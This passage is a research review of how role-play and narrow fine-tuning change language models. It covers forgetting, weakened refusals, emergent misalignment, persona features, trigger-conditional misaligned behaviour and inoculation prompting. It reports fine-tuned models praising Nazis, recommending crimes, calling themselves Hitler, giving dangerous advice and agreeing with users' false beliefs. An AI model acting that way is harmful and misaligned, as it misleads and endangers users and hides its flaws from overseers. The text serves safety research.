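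All of these methods still require researchers to find the people first and collect data from them. Li and colleagues' technique can place a retired farmer among the other respondents only after he has answered some of the questions. If no polling company has ever surveyed people-smugglers, the model has no survey data on them, and an operator can only write a description and hope that the model fills in the rest correctly.

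## What does a model lose when it is fine-tuned to play a role?

Fine-tuning a model on an uncommon role is worthwhile only if the model stays good at the other things people use it for. In 2023, Wang and colleagues doubted that a model trained this way would still play common roles well, and Ma and colleagues doubted that it would still solve general problems. Researchers have since tested general skills fairly often but common roles hardly at all. The clearest loss they have found, which the 2023 survey did not raise, is that some models refuse fewer harmful requests after role-play training.

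### Why training on one thing damages another

A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so training that makes it better at playing a pirate can also change how it does arithmetic. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of loss, called catastrophic forgetting, can affect reasoning and safety as well as accuracy on particular tasks.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets. The best predictor was how far training had moved the model from its original answers on the new task:

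F = average over x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

Here x is a prompt from the new task, π₀ is the original model's probabilities, and π is the trained model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

Their simplest experiment used a small image network trained to recognise digits and clothes. They retrained it on digits alone and counted any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, so many different sets of answers were correct. Networks that learned an arbitrary set of correct answers forgot a lot about clothes, while the network that learned the set closest to its original outputs forgot the least. Divergence from the original model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting here and 71% in tests on language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation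 of 0.52, and more divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Most role-play training uses replies written by GPT-4, Claude or a novelist, which can be very different from what the model would have written itself. The difference is probably greater for stranger roles. Training on an uncommon role should therefore make a model lose more than training on a common one, which makes the 2023 worry reasonable, but this is only a prediction.

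### What happens to the other roles

A direct test would compare how a model plays a film reviewer before and after it is fine-tuned to play ski-lift inspectors. The closest published experiments each omit part of this test.

In *Neeko*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model on eight of the nine Character-LLM figures and then added the ninth. They argue that if all the characters share one adapter, learning a new character makes the model forget the others. They therefore give each character its own block of adapter weights and leave the existing blocks unchanged when they add another character. A small network selects which block to use for each request. The ninth character scored 5.62 with its own block and 5.48 with a shared adapter, but these scores don't show whether the model forgot the other eight.

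Gan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, come closer. They work for the Chinese video company Kuaishou and wanted a small model that could play characters from one fictional world in a game. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play 25 of these characters in conversations with simulated users, then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on those conversations. They tested the resulting model on a broader set of characters, knowledge of the fictional world, and use of software tools.

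| Measure (out of 100) | Original model | After fine-tuning | After later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with a broad set of characters | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Knowledge of the fictional world | 1.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| Tool use, overall | 24.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Several tool calls at once | 93.0 | 0.5 | 93.5 |
| Recognising that no tool fits | 79.7 | 9.0 | 81.6 |

Portrayals of the broader set of roles did not get worse, which is mildly reassuring about common roles. The smaller Qwen3-4B got better at staying in character, but its score for remembering facts from earlier in the conversation fell from 80.5 to 73.2. That drop may be noise, because the memory test has only one item per conversation.

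*AdaMARP* (2026) reports that training the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on existing role-play datasets, including CoSER's, generally lowered the overall role-play score it got from a benchmark's own judge model. *AdaMARP* also introduces a competing dataset, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, for most characters, a chat model's role-play may already be better than the examples in an older dataset.

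### What happens to general skills

The overall score for tool use in the Kuaishou study fell by half, but the loss was uneven. The model could make a single simple tool call nearly as well as before (71.9, compared with 75.8). It could hardly ever make several calls at once, and it almost always called a tool when none was suitable. The training conversations included some tool use, which may have taught the model to make exactly one call every time.

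Reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model improved the length and variety of its replies but left tool use at 12.6. On-policy distillation restored tool use completely, with the original model as the student that writes the replies and the fine-tuned model as the teacher. However, the student learned little about the fictional world and scored only 9.5. A second round, limited to questions about that world, raised the score to 32.9 without harming tool use. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it learns from its own output.

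Other role-play studies report little or no general loss, but their conclusions depend on what each study compares. In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two base models on supervised examples, half of which were general requests. This training raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average on nine general tests by 4.1 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.3, and they conclude that neither model lost general ability.

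However, an operator who didn't want a role-play model would use the ordinary chat versions, which had gained 11.8 and 3.6 points over the same base models, leaving the role-play versions 7.7 and 4.0 points behind. Role-play training may not have removed any abilities, since the developers of the chat versions presumably trained them on far more data, but an operator who chooses a role-play version still gets a less capable model. *RoleMRC* also tested three role-play models from other developers, and one, Peach-9B, scored 2.5 points below the model it was fine-tuned from.

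*MentalArena* (2024) trained models on psychological roles, using conversations the models had generated about diagnosing and treating mental illness. The models' performance did not decline on most of 21 reasoning and language tasks.

Developers usually limit forgetting by mixing in general data, as CoSER and *RoleMRC* do. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that including pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting, and a developer who doesn't have the original data can have the model generate similar text. A detachable adapter also limits the damage, because removing it restores the original model. But Gan and colleagues found that adapters learned the format of role-play easily and facts about the fictional world poorly, and an uncommon role may need those facts.

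These losses are harder to justify when the starting model is better. When Gan and colleagues repeated their training on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they got no stable improvement, because the model already stayed in character very consistently.

### Ninety-five characters and one safety test

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how role-play training affects refusals. They fine-tuned 95 copies of the chat version of LLaMA 3 8B, one for each English-speaking character in RoleBench. They gave every copy the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was an explicit refusal.

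The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, a drop of 23.7 percentage points. (Zhao and colleagues report the relative fall, 24.05%.) The original model failed to refuse about 8 of the 520 requests, compared with about 131 for the average role-play copy.

Models trained to play more villainous characters lost more of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model trained to play Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of these requests, and the one trained to play Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models trained to play Stephen Hawking and a dignified Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%, respectively.

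Models fine-tuned to play benign characters were affected too. The paper's title refers to Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone carried over into an answer that the original model would have refused to give. The effect of playing Hawking or Queen Catherine is less clear, because Zhao and colleagues don't name the test behind their figures for individual characters. The original model refused 98.5% of requests on AdvBench and 91.4% on BeaverTails. If the figures come from BeaverTails, the model playing Hawking refused only 2.5 points less often than the original, and the one playing Queen Catherine refused no less often.

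Some of this loss may be the price of a better villain. Yi and colleagues blame safety training for weak portrayals of villains, so training that strengthens the portrayal may undo part of the safety training. This doesn't explain the losses among friendly characters. Earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken refusals, whether or not it involves a role. A useful control would have been a copy trained on the same requests with plain answers. Without one, we can't tell how much of the average loss comes from role-play and how much from fine-tuning of any kind. The large differences between characters do show that the role matters. (Whether training on a malicious character also changes a model's values more broadly, as *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates, is a separate question.)

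### Finding the risky training examples

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, safety-aware role-play fine-tuning (SaRFT), keeps every training example but limits how far the model can move on the risky ones. To find those, it calculates how probable the original model considers each training answer y to a request x under three conditions: with no added prompt, with the character's profile, and with the profile plus instructions to behave badly. It then calculates two scores:

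s_role = ln[π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = ln[π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref is the probability with no added prompt, π_role is the probability with the profile, and π_unsafe is the probability with the bad instructions as well. SaRFT flags the example if s_unsafe is greater than s_role.

Suppose one of Gaston's answers has a probability of 0.001 with no prompt, 0.004 with his profile and 0.006 with the bad instructions. (Real answers are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.) Then s_role is ln 4, or 1.39, and s_unsafe is ln 6, or 1.79, so SaRFT flags the answer. Both scores divide by the no-prompt probability, so SaRFT flags any answer that the bad instructions make more likely than the profile alone does.

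Training then minimises

L = L_CE + λL_KL, where L_KL = Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss over all the examples. L_KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities, p, have moved from the original model's, p_ref, on the flagged examples only. The constant λ sets the weight of L_KL.

To continue the example, suppose the original model would respond to a dangerous idea with a warning 90% of the time and a joke 10% of the time. If training changes this to 80% and 20%, L_KL is 0.04. If it makes the two equally likely, L_KL is 0.51. The penalty is small if the model becomes a little more like Gaston, but large if it changes a lot.

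SaRFT flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Zhao and colleagues call the flagged data "harmful", but Gaston's flagged answers were mainly more abrasive and exaggerated than his others. Hawking's flagged answers were less specific to him, so limiting how much the model learns from them should hardly hurt the portrayal.

### How much safety SaRFT recovers

Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten characters, of whom four were mostly good, four were mostly bad and two were mixed. They averaged refusals over three sets of harmful requests, so their results are not directly comparable with the averages for 95 characters, which used one set. The table gives the results when training updated all of each model's weights.

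| Model | Role-play: before | Plain fine-tuning | SaRFT | Refusals: before | Plain fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.50 | 26.62 | 26.91 | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.84 | 26.44 | 26.33 | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.91 | 28.58 | 28.69 | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

SaRFT recovered 56% to 82% of the lost refusals and scored within 0.3 points of plain fine-tuning on role-play. The best of the four competing training methods brought LLaMA's refusal rate to only 78.1%. Another method, which adjusts the fine-tuned model's word choices as it writes, kept the refusal rate at 94.5% but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play.

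With LoRA adapters, SaRFT kept refusal rates between 92.9% and 97.0% on the three models, but the improvement in role-play was between a seventh and a fifth smaller than with plain fine-tuning.

Flagging seems to account for only about 30% of SaRFT's gain in refusals over plain fine-tuning. The other 70% came from keeping the model near its original behaviour on some of the data, since LLaMA's refusals already reached 82.9% when Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to a random set of examples of the same size. Flagging also improved role-play, with SaRFT scoring 26.91 and the random version 25.64.

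### What refusal rates miss

The role-play scores in this study measure word overlap with answers that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote. RoleBench's answers are short, averaging 24 words in the sample that *RoleMRC* used, so a model can raise its score by learning to be brief, and some of the improvement may have little to do with how well it plays a role.

Refusal rate is a narrow measure of safety, too. In one test question, the user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. The original model warned that it could be fatal. After plain fine-tuning, the model playing Gaston laughed and boasted that "no one drinks like Gaston". The SaRFT version called the idea ridiculous and said in Gaston's voice that bleach would be extremely dangerous. The first and third answers are much safer than the second, but a judge looking for explicit refusals could reasonably count none of them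 as refusals.

A model can appear safer because it has lost a skill. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, LLaMA's average refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1% after plain fine-tuning, while Qwen's and Gemma's rose by 2 and 6 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Gemma refused more often because role-play training had made them worse at understanding some of the more complicated prompts.

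Fine-tuning on roles doesn't have to reduce refusals, either. In the Kuaishou study, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B avoided politically sensitive subjects in 97.7% of tests, up from 82.0%, and resisted attempts to make it break character in 73.5%, up from 42.5%. Its training conversations included users who tried to trick the character, so it had examples of how to respond. Kuaishou used its own tests, which covered different requests from those in AdvBench, but the result suggests that refusals depend more on what the characters say in the training data than on the role-play itself.

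Zhao and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters and say that the effect on larger ones needs study. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five models, including LLaMA 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, on real conversations whose answers had been rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. Warmth is a manner rather than a role, but companion characters usually need it.

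The warm models refused AdvBench's requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, LLaMA 3.1 8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. But on questions about facts, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When two of the original models were instead trained on the same conversations in a cold tone, they did nearly as well as before or better, so the warmth, rather than the fine-tuning itself, seems to be responsible for the extra errors.

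The usual safety and ability tests would have missed most of this damage. A developer who trains a companion should also check whether it still corrects users who are wrong, especially when they say they are sad, because that is when the gap between the warm and original models was widest.

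## Can training on one role change how the model behaves everywhere?

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after role-play training might otherwise behave as before. More seriously, it might also adopt some of the role's values even when nobody has asked it to play a role. The first strong evidence that narrow training can change a model this broadly came from an experiment on computer code that involved no role.

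### Insecure code and a changed assistant

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among these answers. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data.

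The main test used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure answers to the same programming requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but its users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the eight questions. Since the second control learned from the same answers as the misaligned model, the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment.

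In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. GPT-4o scored 30 answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
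| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The GPT results are the clearest because training on secure code didn't harm the GPT models. Both Qwen models got worse after training on either secure or insecure code. Qwen3 was even less coherent after secure code (45.6 out of 100) than after insecure code (51.2), so general damage probably accounts for part of its drop. GPT-4o still scored 95.8 for coherence after training on insecure code.

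Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. A developer who tests only refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

### The kind of speaker who would write the data

One explanation builds on the idea that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker and that later training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default. Fine-tuning on an answer then gives more weight to the speakers who would probably have written it:

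w′ₖ ∝ wₖ Pₖ(y|x)

Here wₖ is the weight of speaker k before training, and Pₖ(y|x) is the probability that this speaker gives answer y to request x. The new weight, w′ₖ, is the product of the two, rescaled so that all the new weights add up to one.

Suppose a careful engineer has 98% of the weight and a saboteur has 2%. The engineer leaves an unannounced flaw in 1% of answers and the saboteur in 50%. After training on one flawed answer, we multiply each weight by the matching rate and get 0.0098 and 0.0100, so the two have about equal weight. A second flawed answer raises the saboteur's weight to about 98%. But if the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both the engineer and the saboteur might supply it every time. The weights would then stay at 98% and 2%, because the answer is equally likely from either one. This would explain why openly requested flaws did so much less harm.

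The formula is only an analogy, because fine-tuning adjusts billions of numbers and doesn't use a list of speakers. The example also leaves out careless programmers, who write insecure code without meaning harm. The persona explanation needs evidence that training strengthens something like a malicious speaker inside the model.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that evidence. They first showed that training on wrong advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same subjects caused no such change.

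The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number, it contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training used a representation the model already had. The trained model sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

To find the representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had about 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on wrong advice, then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activity as it wrote.

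The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, such as deliberately bad advice given as a joke.

This is good evidence for the persona explanation because the researchers changed the features directly and saw the behaviour change. But it doesn't show that a single evil character accounts for all of the changes. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model.

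OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined features that became less active in misaligned models. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every affected model and left the answers coherent. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any different persona partly suppresses the default one. If that is right, even role-play training on pleasant characters could weaken the default behaviour, but the experiments covered only training on bad advice.

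### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and collaborators, developed a related method that starts from a trait chosen in advance, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A persona vector is a steering vector, like the one that made simulated patients forgetful, calculated from answers that show the trait and answers that avoid it. Researchers can use it to strengthen the trait or to measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model towards the trait. The paper reported that shifts measured this way correlated strongly with personality changes after fine-tuning.

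Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers even as examples, so they could not extract an evil vector from it. They could still bring out the trait in the original model by adding an evil vector taken from a fine-tuned variant. Safety training may therefore have suppressed the trait without removing it, although fine-tuning the variant may have created part of what the vector transferred.

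Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, made a similar transfer between two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their pre-training. The transplanted direction made only 2.83% of the answers misaligned, but this suggests that pre-training supplies part of the persona. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses this direction depends on the training method, so a result from full fine-tuning may not hold for a small adapter.

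### Answers written in an evil role

None of this training data was written to portray a character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* tested whether a role in the data has a larger effect than errors do. The researchers told GPT-5 to answer as an evil assistant and collected 6,000 answers each on health, careers and car maintenance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and compared the resulting models with models trained on OpenAI's wrong advice.

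The models trained on evil answers became far more misaligned, while those trained on wrong advice scored close to zero on misalignment. Training on wrong advice lowered scores across subject areas on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but training on evil answers hardly changed them. An ordinary test of ability would therefore not have detected the change in how the evil-trained models treated people.

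The comparison doesn't fully separate character from content. GPT-5's instructions called for overt malice and an intention to cause suffering, so the evil answers probably contained more harmful material than the wrong ones. A fairer test would use equally dangerous advice, written once with malice and once as an honest mistake. The near-zero result for wrong advice is also surprising, because other researchers have found emergent misalignment in both Llama and Qwen models trained on bad medical advice. The difference between evil and wrong answers may be smaller where wrong advice has its usual effect.

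When the researchers trained models on one subject and tested them on others, the evil trait showed up more weakly than the other two traits, flattery and confidently making up facts. This may be because a model can flatter or make up facts in answer to almost any question, while its remaining safety training still suppresses malice. The study also found that fine-tuning can produce harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

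### Harmless facts that bring in a whole role

Training data can introduce a new speaker without being harmful or wrong. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

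Old bird names are harmless, but a Victorian naturalist is much more likely to use them consistently than a modern assistant. The persona explanation therefore predicts a shift towards the Victorian persona, though not with certainty, because a modern historian of ornithology would use the same names and still know about computers.

Another experiment in *Weird Generalization* mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 answers had the same unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues asked models trained on this data for their names in that format, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. The models also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

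A prompt can have the same effect without training. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* gave Llama 3.3 70B similar biographical facts in its prompt. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions eventually fell from about 92 to 53. A model can therefore infer a whole person from a few harmless details, and fine-tuning may make that inference permanent.

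Data about uncommon roles could have side effects of this kind. Fine-tuning a model on interviews with retired ski-lift inspectors might teach it the job but also lead it to answer unrelated questions as if it were 1985. Checking the interviews for factual errors would not reveal this problem.

### Naming the role in the training prompt

If the default changes because training data suggest a new speaker, telling the model in advance who is speaking should reduce the change. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by adding to each training example a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing the instruction when using the model.

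In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, it learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already called for Spanish, the model did not learn to use it by default.

The training loss suggests why this might work. Fine-tuning reduces −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. If that probability is 1%, the loss is 4.6. If the label raises it to 50%, the loss is only 0.7, which leaves much less loss for training to reduce by changing the model. The model may also apply what it learns only when the label is present.

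Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared. An instruction that described writing code in similar words without mentioning errors did not have this effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

They also tested named roles. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals. The label "You are Bob" kept the model from answering in Spanish by default about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The label "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals, and it is unclear why. A name can therefore serve as a label, but only if the model already associates it with the behaviour, which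 would be a problem for a role the model has never encountered.

A role-play instruction may even work better than a plain description of the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the trait before training, possibly because the model refused. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced more of it. Earlier work found that instructions which bring out a trait more strongly also tend to be better at keeping it out of the model's default behavior.

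### When the behaviour escapes its label

Labelling training data with an instruction can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code labelled with the malicious-assistant instruction. The models looked almost normal when given no instruction at test time, but innocent instructions, such as one describing the model as truthful, led to misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

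Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without an instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training instruction, the nine models analysed did so almost every time. Some also did so when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make a model call itself Hitler.

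A more specific label worked better. It told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might have. None of the models trained with it called themselves Hitler without an instruction, and the behaviour returned only when the instructions closely resembled the label. Dubiński and colleagues warn against treating this as a reliable pattern because they tried only two labels on this data.

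They also found a weakness in the original control experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on openly requested insecure code looked normal on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded like the training requests. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. Stating a purpose in the training data therefore greatly reduces the change in default behaviour, but doesn't fully prevent it in some models.

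Labels work better if the training answers resemble what the model would have written itself. In a test on deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in about 22% of responses with the label present after training on another model's answers, and in about 12% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also stopped similar but harmless instructions from causing any misalignment. In separate experiments on forgetting, models forgot less when they learned from their own output.

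### Training on villains and patients

Most role-play training includes a label for the role. CoSER's prompts name the character and describe the scene, and Eeyore's contain the patient's profile. If the prompt says "You are Professor Moriarty", a good-natured actor would write the same threats as a real criminal, so the threats are little evidence that the speaker is malicious. The evil answers in *Character as a Latent Variable* seem to have had no such label in training, so they are a better guide to the effects of villainous text that gets into ordinary assistant data than to the effects of training on clearly marked villains.

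The label should be specific, because "Moriarty, speaking to Holmes in this scene" probably ties the behaviour to fewer situations than "play a villain" does. But labels are likely to give the least protection on a role-play service, because its users constantly write role-play prompts. If training ties cruelty to the words "you are playing", a child who asks for a funny pirate might get some of that cruelty too. A developer could check for this by giving the trained model harmless roles that weren't in the training data and asking it ordinary questions in each one.

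Simulated patients raise a milder form of the same problem. A model playing a patient with depression should sound hopeless, but not when it is helping someone plan a week's meals. If a developer trained a model on thousands of patients' replies with no profile in the prompt, the persona explanation predicts that some of the hopelessness would become part of the model's default behavior. Including the profile in every example should limit most of it to patient roles. These are predictions, since none of the experiments on emergent misalignment used patient data.

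Training on human data can shift a model's default behavior even when the data are harmless, which matters for the 2023 proposal to train on real people. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people. After five to ten training steps, the model became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers. People don't write like an assistant, so training on their text may weaken the assistant persona in addition to whatever else it teaches. But the result is hard to interpret, because an incoherent model can give bad answers without having taken on a new persona.

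Keeping the role in a detachable adapter avoids much of this problem, because the operator can leave the adapter off when the model plans meals.

### Drifting away from the assistant role

A model can leave its default role with no further training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues' *The Assistant Axis* compared models' internal activity as they played many different characters. The main difference between characters was how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Consultants and other helpful professionals were close to it, while mystical or theatrical figures were far from it. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant made the model more likely to identify as someone else.

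Lu and colleagues also tracked models along this axis during conversations. The models tended to drift away from the Assistant when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, and this drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies. Limiting how far the models' activity could move along the axis made them more stable. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant role.

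This seems to conflict with the finding that assigned personas fade during long conversations and models return to their default behaviour. But the personas faded fastest when users asked for ordinary help, which is what an assistant provides. Conversations about feelings or the nature of the self resemble those people have with friends, therapists and gurus. In both cases, the conversation seems to move the model towards the kind of speaker who would normally take part in it.

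The drift described in *The Assistant Axis* ends with the conversation. But companions and practice patients are meant to have emotional conversations, where a model's default persona is already least stable. Fine-tuning a model for these roles could weaken that persona further in such conversations.

### Whether good conduct spreads as easily

If bad examples can change a model everywhere, good examples might do the same. Anthropic has reported evidence for and against this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical problems, its own misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should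 act and why.

But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a case of poor generalisation, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. When they trained on situations like those in the test, the test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not. A model can learn to behave well in one recognisable kind of dilemma without changing much elsewhere. Advice that includes reasons may carry over better because the reasons apply to many situations. The result is promising, but the experiments don't show how well the method works on newer models.

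The example of the engineer and the saboteur suggests another reason why bad conduct might spread more easily than good conduct. One flawed answer raised the saboteur's weight from 2% to about 50%, whereas one sound answer would raise the engineer's only from 98% to 99%, because a sound answer was already expected. Good examples therefore give a model that already behaves well little new information about who is speaking. They should have more effect on a model that behaves badly.

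Experiments on repairing misaligned models partly support this. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment.

However, the repair may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then passed the standard test, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to answer in a format like that of the code data, about ten times as often as without the format. Mixing good and bad data from the start left much more misalignment. With 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the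 time on the standard questions and 25% of the time in the code format. Training on good conversation can therefore improve a model's behaviour in many situations without removing the bad behaviour in situations like those where the model learned it.

### Explanations without a new persona

The persona explanation has several rivals. One is that harmful behaviour spreads to questions that the model represents much like its training questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which test questions would get misaligned answers. Training and test questions also shifted the activity in overlapping directions. Costa and Vicente cite another 2026 study, *Emergent misalignment is not magical*, in which a question's distance from the centre of the training data predicted harmful answers.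 Telling a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning causes a general switch to an evil character.

Similarity is better at explaining which questions are affected than what the answers are like. Insecure code and praise for Nazis have little in common except that the same sort of person might produce both. The two explanations may therefore be partly compatible, with similarity determining which questions bring out the new behaviour and the persona determining its content.

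Another possibility is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. To write insecure code and remain helpful elsewhere, a model has to learn both a bad habit and when not to apply it, while a model that becomes harmful in general only has to learn the habit. This could explain, without referring to characters, why misalignment spreads, but it doesn't explain why training on old bird names should make a model respond as if it were in the Victorian era.

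Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Characters also answered repeated questions less consistently. Across four models, consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

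Much of the lost consistency therefore comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind, so training a role-play model on unrelated tasks could make it less consistent in its roles. GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 trials of a task that used the same answer format but no character, which suggests that the models had not simply become bad at following instructions.

On a questionnaire about morals, the misaligned models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly when they answered as themselves, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when they played toxic characters. This counts against the idea that training merely selects a toxic character, though such a character might lie on the questionnaire.

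Results from Tan and colleagues are also hard to explain with personas. They trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became somewhat misaligned, although bad taste doesn't imply malice. A sarcastic persona could account for this, since a person who praises out-of-tune recorders may well be joking, and the features OpenAI found influential included several for sarcasm. But the persona explanation can be fitted to almost any speaker after the fact, so researchers need to use it to make predictions in advance.

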